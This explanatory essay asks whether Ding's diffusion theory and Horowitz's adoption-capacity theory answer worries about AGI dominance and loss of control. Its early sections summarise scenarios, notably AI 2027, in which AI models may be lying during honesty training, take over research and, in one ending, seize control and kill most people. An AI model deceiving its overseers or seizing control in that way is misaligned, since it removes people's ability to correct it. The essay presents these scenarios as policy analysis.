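# Do theories of technology diffusion and military adoption answer worries about AGI and loss of control?

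## What is the disagreement about?

Scholars of international relations have long asked which countries gain power from new technology. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz both answer that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. In Ding's diffusion theory, states rise when they spread broadly useful technologies, such as electricity, through their industries better than rivals do. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the money and organizational change an innovation requires determine which militaries adopt it and who gains.

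Another group of writers, many of whom have worked at AI companies or in AI safety research, expect AI to break this pattern. They think developers could build machines that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and that the consequences might arrive too fast for gradual adoption to matter much. Some fear that the first country to build them will dominate the rest, while others fear that nobody will control the machines. The disagreement is over whether the historical pattern gives good reason to discount either fear.

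### Four terms

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most sectors, and brings its full benefits only after people make other changes to suit it. Electricity is the usual example. It lights shops and drives factory machines, but a factory owner who replaces a steam engine with an electric motor gains little until they also change the building and the work routine.

Diffusion is a technology's spread into wide and effective use, as distinct from its invention. Engineers had a working handheld mobile phone by 1973. Mobile phones diffused over the following decades, as networks grew, handsets got cheap and taxi drivers began to find their passengers by phone.

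The balance of power is the distribution of economic and military strength among states. It is relative, so a state can grow and still lose power if its rivals grow faster. Similarly, if one of a town's two supermarkets grows by a tenth while the other doubles, the first sells more than before but has much less influence over prices.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. For example, one program might keep a small company's books, answer its customers, draft its contracts and write its software as well as its staff do. The security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) complained in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose essays are among the main texts of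 this debate. According to Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, he uses the term for AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Many of the strongest predictions about world dominance concern superintelligence, with AGI as the stage just before it.

### The AGI-centered view

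The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other assets big enough for complete world domination, as a participant noted in Katja Grace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even after a thousandfold jump in its productivity. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

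So proponents of the view need a reason to expect rapid change, and they find one in recursive self-improvement, a four-step loop in which AI is used to build better AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents this loop as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

1. A company trains a model that is good at the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
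2. Its researchers use the model in-house and get more done. OpenBrain's Agent-1 speeds up its work on algorithms by half, so that a week with the model yields what a week and a half would yield without it.
3. Faster research produces a better model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. Agent-2 triples the pace.
4. Eventually the models do the research better than the staff do, and people stop setting the pace.

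AI 2027 limits how much AI can speed up AI progress. Its multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which it counts as about half of AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but overall algorithmic progress is only four times faster because research requires more than coding. Returns also diminish. If AI multiplied the pace by a hundred, a training cost that used to halve every year would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off.

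Even with those brakes, the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland and his co-authors thought the jump from research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly go five times slower or faster than they wrote it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later.

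This loop happens inside the developer, which is important for a theory about uptake. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public and uses it for AI research. The loop therefore needs only one adopter, and that adopter already has the computers, the staff and the motive.

Aschenbrenner had made a similar forecast a year earlier in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. According to the abstract of a 2024 talk he gave at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected hundreds of millions of AGIs to automate AI research after that. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he argued that a state can survive falling behind on hypersonic missiles or stealth, since it can make up for it elsewhere, but cannot survive falling behind on superintelligence.

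His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 deaths against 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He then supposes that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had.

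The comparison is weak because the coalition had more than better designs in 1991. It had also bought the equipment in quantity and trained with it for years, and Ding and Horowitz base their theories on this slow process. Aschenbrenner has two replies. He forecasts very fast diffusion, in which robot factories could turn out drones and interceptors by the million. He also argues that diffusion might not be needed if self-improvement is quick, because a lead of months might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", for instance through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces.

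### Dominance and loss of control

The disagreement is about two claims. The first-mover claim is that whoever first builds AGI gains a decisive and lasting advantage over other states. The loss-of-control claim is that AI systems could act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct, or that people could give AI so much control that they cannot take it back.

Writers often state the two worries together. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary in The Dispatch, warns in a single sentence that superintelligence might make its designer hugely powerful and might also escape human control entirely. Others have kept the worries apart. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separated the "control problem", how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the "political problem", how to get the people whom AI empowers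 to use it for the common good. Jim Mitre (2025), who works at the research organization RAND, made a similar separation for a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He listed a sudden "wonder weapon" for the first mover as one problem and an AGI that breaks out and acts on its own as another. A shift in military balances as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, also on his list, is the closest of the five to what Ding and Horowitz study.

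The argument for loss of control is mostly about training. In *AI 2027*, developers cannot directly set a model's goals or inspect them afterwards. They train it on examples and watch its behaviour. When Agent-3 fabricates less data as its honesty training goes on, they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The models then take over the research, including the job of shaping their successors' goals. In the darker of the story's two endings, officials and executives hand over more and more decisions because the systems are so capable and rival countries are doing the same. By 2030 people still formally approve some things, but the AIs run nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland has said that details like these are individually unlikely, and put the chance of AIs having the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

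Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose only the first-mover claim is true. An American company reaches superintelligence a year before anyone else, and its systems do what their operators tell them. Within months the government uses them to disable a rival's command networks and locate its nuclear submarines, and no other state ever catches up. A very small group of people controls the AI throughout. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats this as a separate danger, because a system that gave a state such power abroad would also give whoever ran it unprecedented power at home.

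Suppose only the loss-of-control claim is true. Several companies in two countries stay within a month or two of one another, and neither state pulls ahead. Each government lets AI run its research, then its logistics, then its military planning, because the other is doing the same. The systems were trained with similar methods and share a fault that no developer caught. Neither state has gained an advantage, and people can no longer take back control of these decisions.

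The second world has serious proponents. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which OpenBrain has two competitors only a month behind. Bostrom had already argued against the idea that many rival AIs would hold each other in check. He observed that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw.

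The claims share the premise that AI will improve quickly. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. If they improved gradually, other states would have time to keep up. They note that the theoretical risk of losing control is also highest when the improvement is sudden. Evidence of slow progress would therefore count against both claims. Evidence of slow adoption would not count against them in the same way, because a model can improve quickly inside a company while the rest of the economy is still learning to use last year's version.

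The claims conflict in one respect. The first-mover claim assumes that the country that gets there first keeps control of its AIs. In the dark ending of *AI 2027*, the United States keeps its lead over China but does not benefit, because the American AIs are not working for it. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem and uses it to argue for a bigger lead, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on safety, while a country two months ahead could not. His argument makes safety a reason to win the race, which helps explain why the two worries came to look like one.

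### What each side is trying to explain

Diffusion theory and adoption-capacity theory explain how the relative power of states changes over decades. Their evidence comes from countries and armed forces that adopted a technology well or badly. Arguments about loss of control concern whether people keep control of AI systems at all, and the decisive events may take only months and happen inside one laboratory.

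The theories and the worries concern different outcomes as well as different timescales. The theories deal with relative power, so when one state's share falls, another's rises. Loss of control could leave every state worse off, and a measure of relative power would not show it. The balance of power between two countries might remain stable even if both had handed their affairs to machines they could not correct.

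Allan Dafoe, who has also written with Ding on electricity, AI and military power, described the two outlooks in a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The "superintelligence perspective" focuses on a machine agent vastly more capable than people, and is most useful if AI improves itself rapidly. The other perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, in some ways like steam power or computers, and directs attention to wages, surveillance, military power and nuclear stability. Dafoe called them "not mutually exclusive". He thought someone who worries mainly about superintelligence could still use the second perspective to anticipate the political and economic conditions in which superintelligence would emerge.

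Lindsay's scepticism about AGI is more sweeping than either theory and separate from both. He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks judgment about goals and values remains a human function that computers cannot take over. If he is right, neither worry about AGI arises, and no theory of adoption is needed to dismiss them. Diffusion theory, by contrast, is consistent with AGI arriving next year, so long as the gains in national power still go to the countries that use it widely.

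### Three ways a theory can bear on a worry

Suppose that a theory is entirely true, and ask what happens to the worry. There are three possible answers.

The theory may contradict the worry. If the countries that spread a technology best always come out ahead, no matter who invents it, then being first to build AGI is not enough to gain lasting dominance. This argument depends on whether the theory covers AGI, and proponents of the first-mover claim deny that it does.

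A theory of diffusion or adoption may weaken one premise of the worry about loss of control. Loss of control would then still be possible, but less likely, or likely by fewer routes. In one scenario, generals and grid operators hand control of the army and the power grid to AIs by 2030. Slow adoption of new technology by such organizations would make this scenario less plausible, but not one in which an AI steals the access it needs.

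A theory of diffusion or adoption may also have no bearing on a worry, leaving it as likely to be true as before. Whether a model's training gave it the goals its developers intended is a question about machine learning, and how fast hospitals or navies take up new tools is not evidence about it. The theory could be right about everything it covers and still give no reason to worry less about the model's goals. But a worry that one theory doesn't address may still be wrong for other reasons.

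## How does diffusion theory explain which states gain power?

Ding started from the economics of general-purpose technologies. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three characteristics of these technologies: wide use, continual improvement and innovational complementarities. The third means that improving the technology makes invention more profitable in the industries that use it, and their inventions in turn make it worthwhile to improve the technology further.

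Electric motors worked this way. As motors became smaller and cheaper, manufacturers had reason to design washing machines and power tools around them, and each new product enlarged the market for motors. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why this loop tends to run slowly. A motor maker collects only part of the value its customers create with its motors. A washing-machine maker whose orders pay for a better motor helps every other user of motors but cannot charge them for it. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the economy as a whole.

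The economic historian Paul David showed how long a new technology can take to spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing, and they reached 55 percent only in 1919.

A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, with belts running from the shaft to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed a building strong enough to carry the shafts, or had to crowd the machines that used the most power around the engine. They could build on one floor, arrange machines in the order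 of the work, and stop one for repair while the others ran.

All this required a new factory, and David pointed out that an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to scrap it. Few architects and engineers yet knew how to design the new kind. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped only in the 1920s, and David traced about half of the acceleration to electric motors. He was writing with computers in mind. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The history of electrification suggested that the gains from computers would also take time, and American productivity growth did pick up in the 1990s.

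### Two accounts of how states rise

When Ding published *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024, political scientists already had a standard account of how technology lifts one state above another. In this account, leading-sector theory, a state rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

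Ding explained the mechanism to The Wire China by comparing a country to a company with a new smartphone. For a few years nobody else can make one, so the company sells it around the world at a high profit and reinvests the money, until rivals bring out their own versions and the profits shrink. A country that leads in textiles or chemicals also earns high export profits for a limited time, and reinvesting them keeps its productivity growing.

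In leading-sector theory, the gains come early, while the monopoly lasts. Diffusion theory places them decades after the technology's first practical version, because the complementary changes take that long.

They also disagree about which phase of technological change gives a state its advantage. Ding identifies three phases: invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion. He accepts that innovation can be decisive for some products, such as a new drug. With a general-purpose technology, several advanced economies usually share the early breakthroughs, and one gains a lead later by using the technology in more places.

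The number of industries that gain from a technology also matters. Suppose one booming industry makes up 3 percent of a country's output and doubles its productivity. The country then produces about 3 percent more with the same workers and capital. If a general-purpose technology instead raises productivity by only a tenth, but in industries that make up 80 percent of output, the country produces about 8 percent more. A leading-sector theorist would reply that the booming industry also brings in export profits and spreads its methods to other industries. That is true, but the second effect is already a kind of diffusion.

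Finally, the theories imply that governments should build different institutions. If states gain power by dominating key industries, a government should fund advanced research, train the best experts, and stop its most valuable technology from leaking abroad. In *Research*, the page of abstracts on his website, Ding instead emphasizes what he calls skill infrastructure, the education systems and technical associations that give more people the engineering skills a particular technology needs.

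A state that spreads the technology better than its rivals has faster productivity growth. If it keeps that up for decades, it ends up with the leading economy, which can pay for armed forces and influence abroad. Inventing the technology still helps. In his 2023 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding said that the state that pioneers a method has a first-mover advantage in adopting it widely and has the people who know the unwritten details. But he thinks the pioneer can waste that advantage, and that a latecomer without old equipment to protect sometimes adopts faster.

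### Why ordinary engineers matter more than stars

In the Sinica podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), Ding summed up the book by saying that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valleys than on having good channels between them and the country's Iowa Cities.

As in David's factories, someone has to redesign each workplace that adopts a technology, and that person needs to know both the technology and the work done there. There are many such workplaces, so a country needs many such people, most of whom only have to be competent. A few outstanding researchers cannot do the job, and their discoveries also cross borders fairly easily. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of the productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

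Ding gives the example of Yuan Wenkai, who runs a warehouse for 4PX Express, a logistics company that the Chinese technology group Alibaba controls. Yuan graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and became an expert in managing automated equipment. He is never going to invent a new kind of AI, but Ding told The Wire China that when he assesses how well a country can spread AI, he is most interested in average technical staff like Yuan.

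Ding also listed national wealth, shared technical standards and competition between firms as factors that affect the speed of adoption. He emphasized skills partly because talent affects all the others. Two countries with equally good engineers could still adopt a technology at different speeds because one has a more competitive market.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding tested the two theories against each other in three industrial revolutions.

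The first runs from about 1760 to 1840, when Britain became the leading economy. Ding looks at machinery, whereas a leading-sector theorist would look to cotton textiles, where Britain dominated world trade. Cheap iron made it possible to mechanize work in many industries at once, and Britain had a large class of mechanics and engineers to do it. Working men could learn the trade at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

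The second case, from 1870 to 1914, is the strongest for Ding's theory because the scientific leader and the economic winner were different countries. German universities and companies led the world in chemistry, and Germany also gained on Britain. But the United States, which was far from the scientific frontier, took over economic leadership. Ding credits American manufacturers' use of machine tools, which cut wood and metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. The owner of a broken rifle could replace the broken part instead of buying a new rifle. The method soon spread from guns to sewing machines and bicycles.

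Chemistry followed a similar path. Ding said at his book launch that German universities dominated chemical research but failed to create the discipline of chemical engineering, according to The GW Hatchet, George Washington University's student newspaper. Chemical engineers learn operations, such as distilling and filtering, that oil refineries, sugar mills and paper plants all need. German firms sold the world's best dyes, but American firms applied basic chemical processes across many industries.

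*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) describes the fear in 1980s Washington that Japan would overtake the United States through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan never did, though it should have if dominating new industries were enough. Ding found that Japanese firms adopted computers much more slowly than American firms, especially in services, and that Japan trained and attracted far fewer software engineers. In Ding's account, less publicized changes, such as small firms switching to computerized records, mattered as much for growth as Japan's success in televisions.

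Three cases are few, so Ding added a statistical chapter that goes beyond the great powers. According to *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of four reviews and a reply by Ding, the chapter compares how well many countries trained software engineers and how far they had adopted computers. Countries with better software training had computerized more, as the theory predicts.

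The result supports Ding's claim that skills lead to adoption. It cannot support the further claim that adoption leads to national power, because very few of the countries in a large sample were ever candidates for world leadership. The direction of cause is also hard to settle, since rich countries can afford both computers and universities, and widespread computer use increases demand for programmers. Japan's case supports Ding's view on this point, because Japan was already rich and still lagged.

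### AI in the United States and China

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", his term for being good at producing new technology but much worse at spreading it. He made this argument in his 2023 testimony and at more length in an article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024). His historical precedent is the Soviet Union. Analysts who judged it by its scientific achievements after the Second World War overestimated its technological strength.

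To measure China's deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted the indicators into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities towards innovation and links between universities and businesses towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group. The table adds two other measures from his testimony.

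| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank on access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

Ding set a low bar for the university count because he wanted to know how many places could train a competent AI engineer. China's best universities are among the world leaders in AI research, but few of its other universities could train such engineers. Ding also found that the United States published more than twice as many AI papers as China that were coauthored by people from universities and companies.

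Ding links the pattern to spending. In 2018 China's public spending on education was a smaller share of its economy than Brazil's, Malaysia's, Mexico's or South Africa's, though China spent far more than any of them on research and development. Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders often refer to past industrial revolutions, and Ding thinks they have drawn the leading-sector lesson from them. In an essay for the China Leadership Monitor, he also named regulatory obstacles as a cause.

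Ding argues that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt expensive industrial software, which a factory buys or not depending on whether it will pay for itself. This contradicts the common belief that Americans invent things and the Chinese put them to use. He grants that China adopted high-speed rail and mobile payments very quickly, but the government could order the railways built and absorb the cost, and mobile payments were cheap and had few credit cards to displace. Ding also noted that China was giving local governments more say over technology policy. He thinks this suits a general-purpose technology, because a central plan for AI written a few years before large language models became dominant would have focused on computer vision.

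These indicators have weaknesses. They all describe a period before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Ding decided which indicators measured innovation and which measured diffusion. The United States averaged only about 27th on diffusion, so a number of countries must have beaten it on many indicators without being close to world leadership. The indicators are therefore most useful for comparing states that are already large. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow raised a broader worry that states are often too optimistic about their own technology, and asked by whose standards uptake counts as successful.

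A more recent measure agrees with Ding's. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated how much of the code published by programmers in different countries was written by AI. The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* puts the share at 29 percent in the United States and 12 percent in China in early 2025. The study calls the American lead modest and shrinking, though, and programmers are probably among the first to take up AI, so their use of it is little evidence of adoption in other workplaces, such as Chinese warehouses.

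Ding kept to his conclusion in his 2025 reply to the roundtable, writing that the United States was well placed to win the race to diffuse AI. He complained that American policymakers still thought in terms of leading sectors and were preoccupied with stopping breakthroughs from leaking to China. He thought it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in the United States. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reported that by the end of that year the book had caught the attention of Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Ding's work published in 2026 turns to how industry associations improve safety in Chinese nuclear power and aviation.

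### How far can the theory be trusted?

Ding claims less for his theory than some of his readers do. In a 2025 interview with the think tank ECIPE, he said that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. It covers only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. In his September 2023 testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he said that his argument was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He had told the congressional commission that it might be right to look at innovation first for questions of prestige, control of supply chains or military power, even though an armed force can be first to field a weapon and still be slow to equip most of its units with it.

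Aschenbrenner's argument for a decisive first-mover lead is mostly about weapons and hacking, the area where Ding is most cautious. Diffusion theory gives a good reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically have the strongest economy twenty years later, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could disable a rival's defences within a few months.

#### Choosing the technology

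A theory about general-purpose technologies must identify them reliably, and economists disagree over how to do it. In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), Alexander Field doubted that the concept was much use to historians, because writers apply the tests loosely and the list of candidates keeps growing. Nicholas Crafts found in a 2004 paper that steam power added little to British productivity before 1830 and had its largest effect after 1850, most of a century after James Watt improved the engine.

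Crafts's result fits Ding's claim about long delays, but it makes his choice of cases harder to defend. Britain's lead was established by about 1840, before steam had most of its economic effect. Similarly, the United States took the lead before 1914, when electric motors were still short of the 55 percent they reached in 1919. So in two of the three cases, the general-purpose technology that most people would name as the most important of its age came too late to explain which state took the lead. Ding relies instead on cheap iron and machine tools, whose timing fits. He has good historical reasons for this, but a sceptic can say that he chose the technology after he knew the result. The choice of the computer is harder to dispute, so this objection is weaker for the Japanese case.

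Drezner made the same point about the future. If nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, he wrote, the theory explains the past but helps little with the present. Ding replied that researchers have begun to identify such technologies using patents, for instance by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. He had told The Wire China that AI is more general than biotechnology or blockchain by such measures and by the range of industries advertising for AI skills. This is decent evidence of AI's breadth, but it doesn't show how long AI's benefits will take to arrive.

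#### What else could explain Japan?

The political scientist David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, however many computers it bought, because it had too few people. He put its population at about a third of America's, though it was closer to half. He also blames Japan's slow growth, less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, on governments that did not carry out reforms and a public that was fairly content without them. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an economy of the same size.

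Ding answered that power depends on an economy's efficiency as well as its size, since a large population also costs a lot to feed and police. By that measure, Japan was a serious challenger. In the first half of the 1990s, its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. China's total output is now around 65 percent, and it is much further behind in efficiency than Japan was.

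However, Ding's two figures for Japan are inconsistent. A country with half as many people and 85 percent of the output per person has an economy about 43 percent as large, not 71 percent. The higher figure presumably uses market exchange rates, which made Japan's economy look larger while the yen was very strong. On the lower figure, Japan had much more catching up to do, and Kang's objection is still partly convincing. Ding also did not respond to the point about failed reforms. Computers and politics may both have held Japan back, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

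#### Which institutions, and who pays for them?

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked how to tell in advance which kinds of training work. If an observer can recognize good skill infrastructure only by the fact that the technology spread, the explanation is circular. Ding accepted that he had not specified which form skill infrastructure should take. The form has changed, from evening lectures for British mechanics to degrees in computer science, but he argued that the function is still to spread engineering knowledge widely and teach it systematically. That is a fair answer about history, but it gives little help to a government deciding what to build next year. The statistical chapter does at least use a measure of software skills that does not depend on whether a country went on to succeed.

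Drezner thought the theory was "devoid of politics" because it leaves out who wins and loses when a technology spreads. Ding suggested in reply that diffusion is politically hard because a policy that helps one key industry has a small group of winners who will lobby for it, while wider training helps many people a little and few of them will campaign for it. He thinks decentralized systems may cope better with this, but he leaves it as a question for further research.

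#### How long is the wait?

The delay that distinguishes the theory also makes it less useful to policymakers. Drezner observed that if Ding is right, a change in the ranking of great powers begins decades before anyone sees it, and no politician plans that far ahead. Ding cited the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds technical training, as the kind of long-term investment he has in mind. He added that his job was to find the answer and that policymakers had to act on it.

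Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, raised a sharper version of this at the book's launch. According to The GW Hatchet, Ding told the audience not to expect significant productivity gains from AI before 2030. Danzig replied that China might invade Taiwan by 2027, and asked what the theory implied for the coming decade as well as the long run. The outcome of a war in that period would depend on the forces and technology each side already had, and a country with an excellent training system would not yet have gained much from it.

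Danzig also called AI the fastest-diffusing invention in the history of the world. If he is right, the delay might be shorter this time, but his remark counts against Ding only if people also reorganize their work around AI faster. People can start using a technology before they reorganize around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a single electric motor had adopted electricity, but most of them had not yet reorganized their factories.

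AI might be an exception to Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen asked whether it is a special case because it replaces workers and could become the main driver of its own spread. Ding did not address this question in his reply, though it is central to his theory, which gives the advantage to countries with many competent engineers because people have to fit the technology to each workplace. An AI system that could study a firm's records, write the software to connect itself to them and show the staff how to use it would do much of that fitting itself. A country short of engineers could then buy or copy what it lacked, and having the best AI and enough computers to run it would matter more than Ding allows. But a shortage of skills explains only part of the delay that David described. Many owners kept their old factories because the factories still made money, and even an unlimited supply of engineers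 would not have changed that.

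## How does adoption-capacity theory explain which militaries gain?

Diffusion theory is about economies, and it applies to military power mainly because richer states can pay for stronger forces. Horowitz studied armed forces directly in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why some new ways of fighting spread quickly while others hardly spread at all, and which states gain as a result.

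Horowitz's book is about major military innovations, which, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, are large changes in how wars are fought that matter to leading militaries and help them turn resources into power more efficiently. A new weapon alone does not qualify. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the innovation was blitzkrieg, the German method of using them together.

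Each innovation has a demonstration point, when other states first see what it can do. For nuclear weapons this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other governments can then copy the innovation, look for a way to counter it, form alliances or stay neutral. The theory is mostly about which states can copy the innovation.

### Money and organization

Financial intensity is the cost of adopting an innovation. It depends mainly on the unit price, but also on whether armed forces can buy the parts commercially. Merchants wanted railways in the nineteenth century, so dense networks soon covered much of the world and no army could keep a lead in railways for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, and very few states have managed to copy them.

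Organizational capital is an armed force's ability to change its tasks, training and hierarchy. To measure it, Horowitz read militaries' internal documents to see how narrowly they defined their job. The US Marine Corps defines its job more broadly than the US Army does, so it should accept new tasks more easily. He also used budgets to see how much each force spent on experiments. Finally, he counted the years since the country had last changed regime or lost a major war, because he expected organizations to become rigid as they age and a catastrophe to give them a fresh start.

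The Yale reviewer was not convinced by the last measure, since an old organization may have survived because it is good at adapting. The reviewer also thought the concept of organizational capital was vague enough to invite circular reasoning, in which a state's success is taken as proof that it had the capital. Ding's critics made the same complaint about skill infrastructure. Horowitz's theory is somewhat less open to this complaint, because an observer can check a budget or the date of a lost war before knowing whether the military adopted anything.

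A state adopts an innovation successfully if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try it. In a set of MIT lecture slides, *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) arranged the theory's predictions by whether the requirements are high or low.

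| Money required | Organizational change required | Speed of spread | Expected effect on power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Helps states that are already powerful; shorter lead for the first mover | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens states that are already powerful; longer lead for the first mover | Blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
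| High | High | Slow | Large and long-lasting; longer lead for the first mover | Carrier warfare |

Powerful states are at risk from innovations that require reorganization because their main advantage is money. They can outspend a challenger on an expensive bomb, but they have more trouble persuading their most successful officers to give up the kind of fighting that made them successful.

Adoption-capacity theory predicts that first movers gain in proportion to how long they remain the only ones with the innovation, and it is also meant to predict how long that will be. Latecomers have an advantage too, because adoption gets easier over time, and they can end up ahead of the pioneer. Horowitz also thought that slow-spreading innovations tend to produce short, lopsided wars, while fast-spreading ones make wars more intense because both sides have them. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf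 War fits the first pattern well.

### Carriers and nuclear weapons

The aircraft carrier is Horowitz's best case of an inventor losing its lead. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he recounts how the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. Britain was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its admirals saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield whose planes could do the attacking.

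Other navies could see the right way to use carriers by the Second World War, but it was hard to copy. A carrier's crew has to run the ship, launch and land aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

How long the American lead in carriers lasted depends on what counts as copying it. The Yale reviewer objected that Horowitz required something like a full American carrier group, so France's smaller carrier, the Charles de Gaulle, would count as a failure. The theory also treats adoption as yes or no. The reviewer pointed out that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, which is little help in comparing their power.

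Nuclear weapons are very expensive and have no civilian version, but using them takes comparatively little skill. The theory predicts that rich states will acquire them without much reorganization and that the first mover's lead will be fairly short. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

North Korea is harder to explain, because it acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the poorest economies in the world. Japan and Germany could afford them but have none, and South Korea gave up its programme after the United States promised to protect it. The Yale reviewer concluded that wanting an innovation matters as much as being able to adopt it. Horowitz treated capacity as necessary but not as a full explanation, and he accepted that threats and domestic politics affect what governments try to do.

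But this concession is significant, because what a state can afford depends partly on how badly its government wants it. States spend anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent of their national income on their armed forces, so a frightened government can multiply its military budget several times.

### Suicide terrorism and the dispute over it

In his most unusual case, Horowitz applies the theory to terrorist groups. In *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), published by the American think tank FPRI, he argued that people should study the spread of suicide bombing as they would that of carriers or blitzkrieg, instead of treating it as exotic. Suicide bombing is cheap, so money should not hold a group back, but its organization might. In a 2010 interview with the think tank CNAS, he said that terrorist groups have budgets and hierarchies as armies do, and that their usual methods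 give some members prestige and the power to block change. A group that reveres its experienced gunmen may not want to build its strategy around volunteers who carry out one attack and die.

He tested this on 233 groups, 41 of which had adopted suicide bombing. Younger groups were more likely to have adopted it, as the theory predicts if organizations grow rigid with age.

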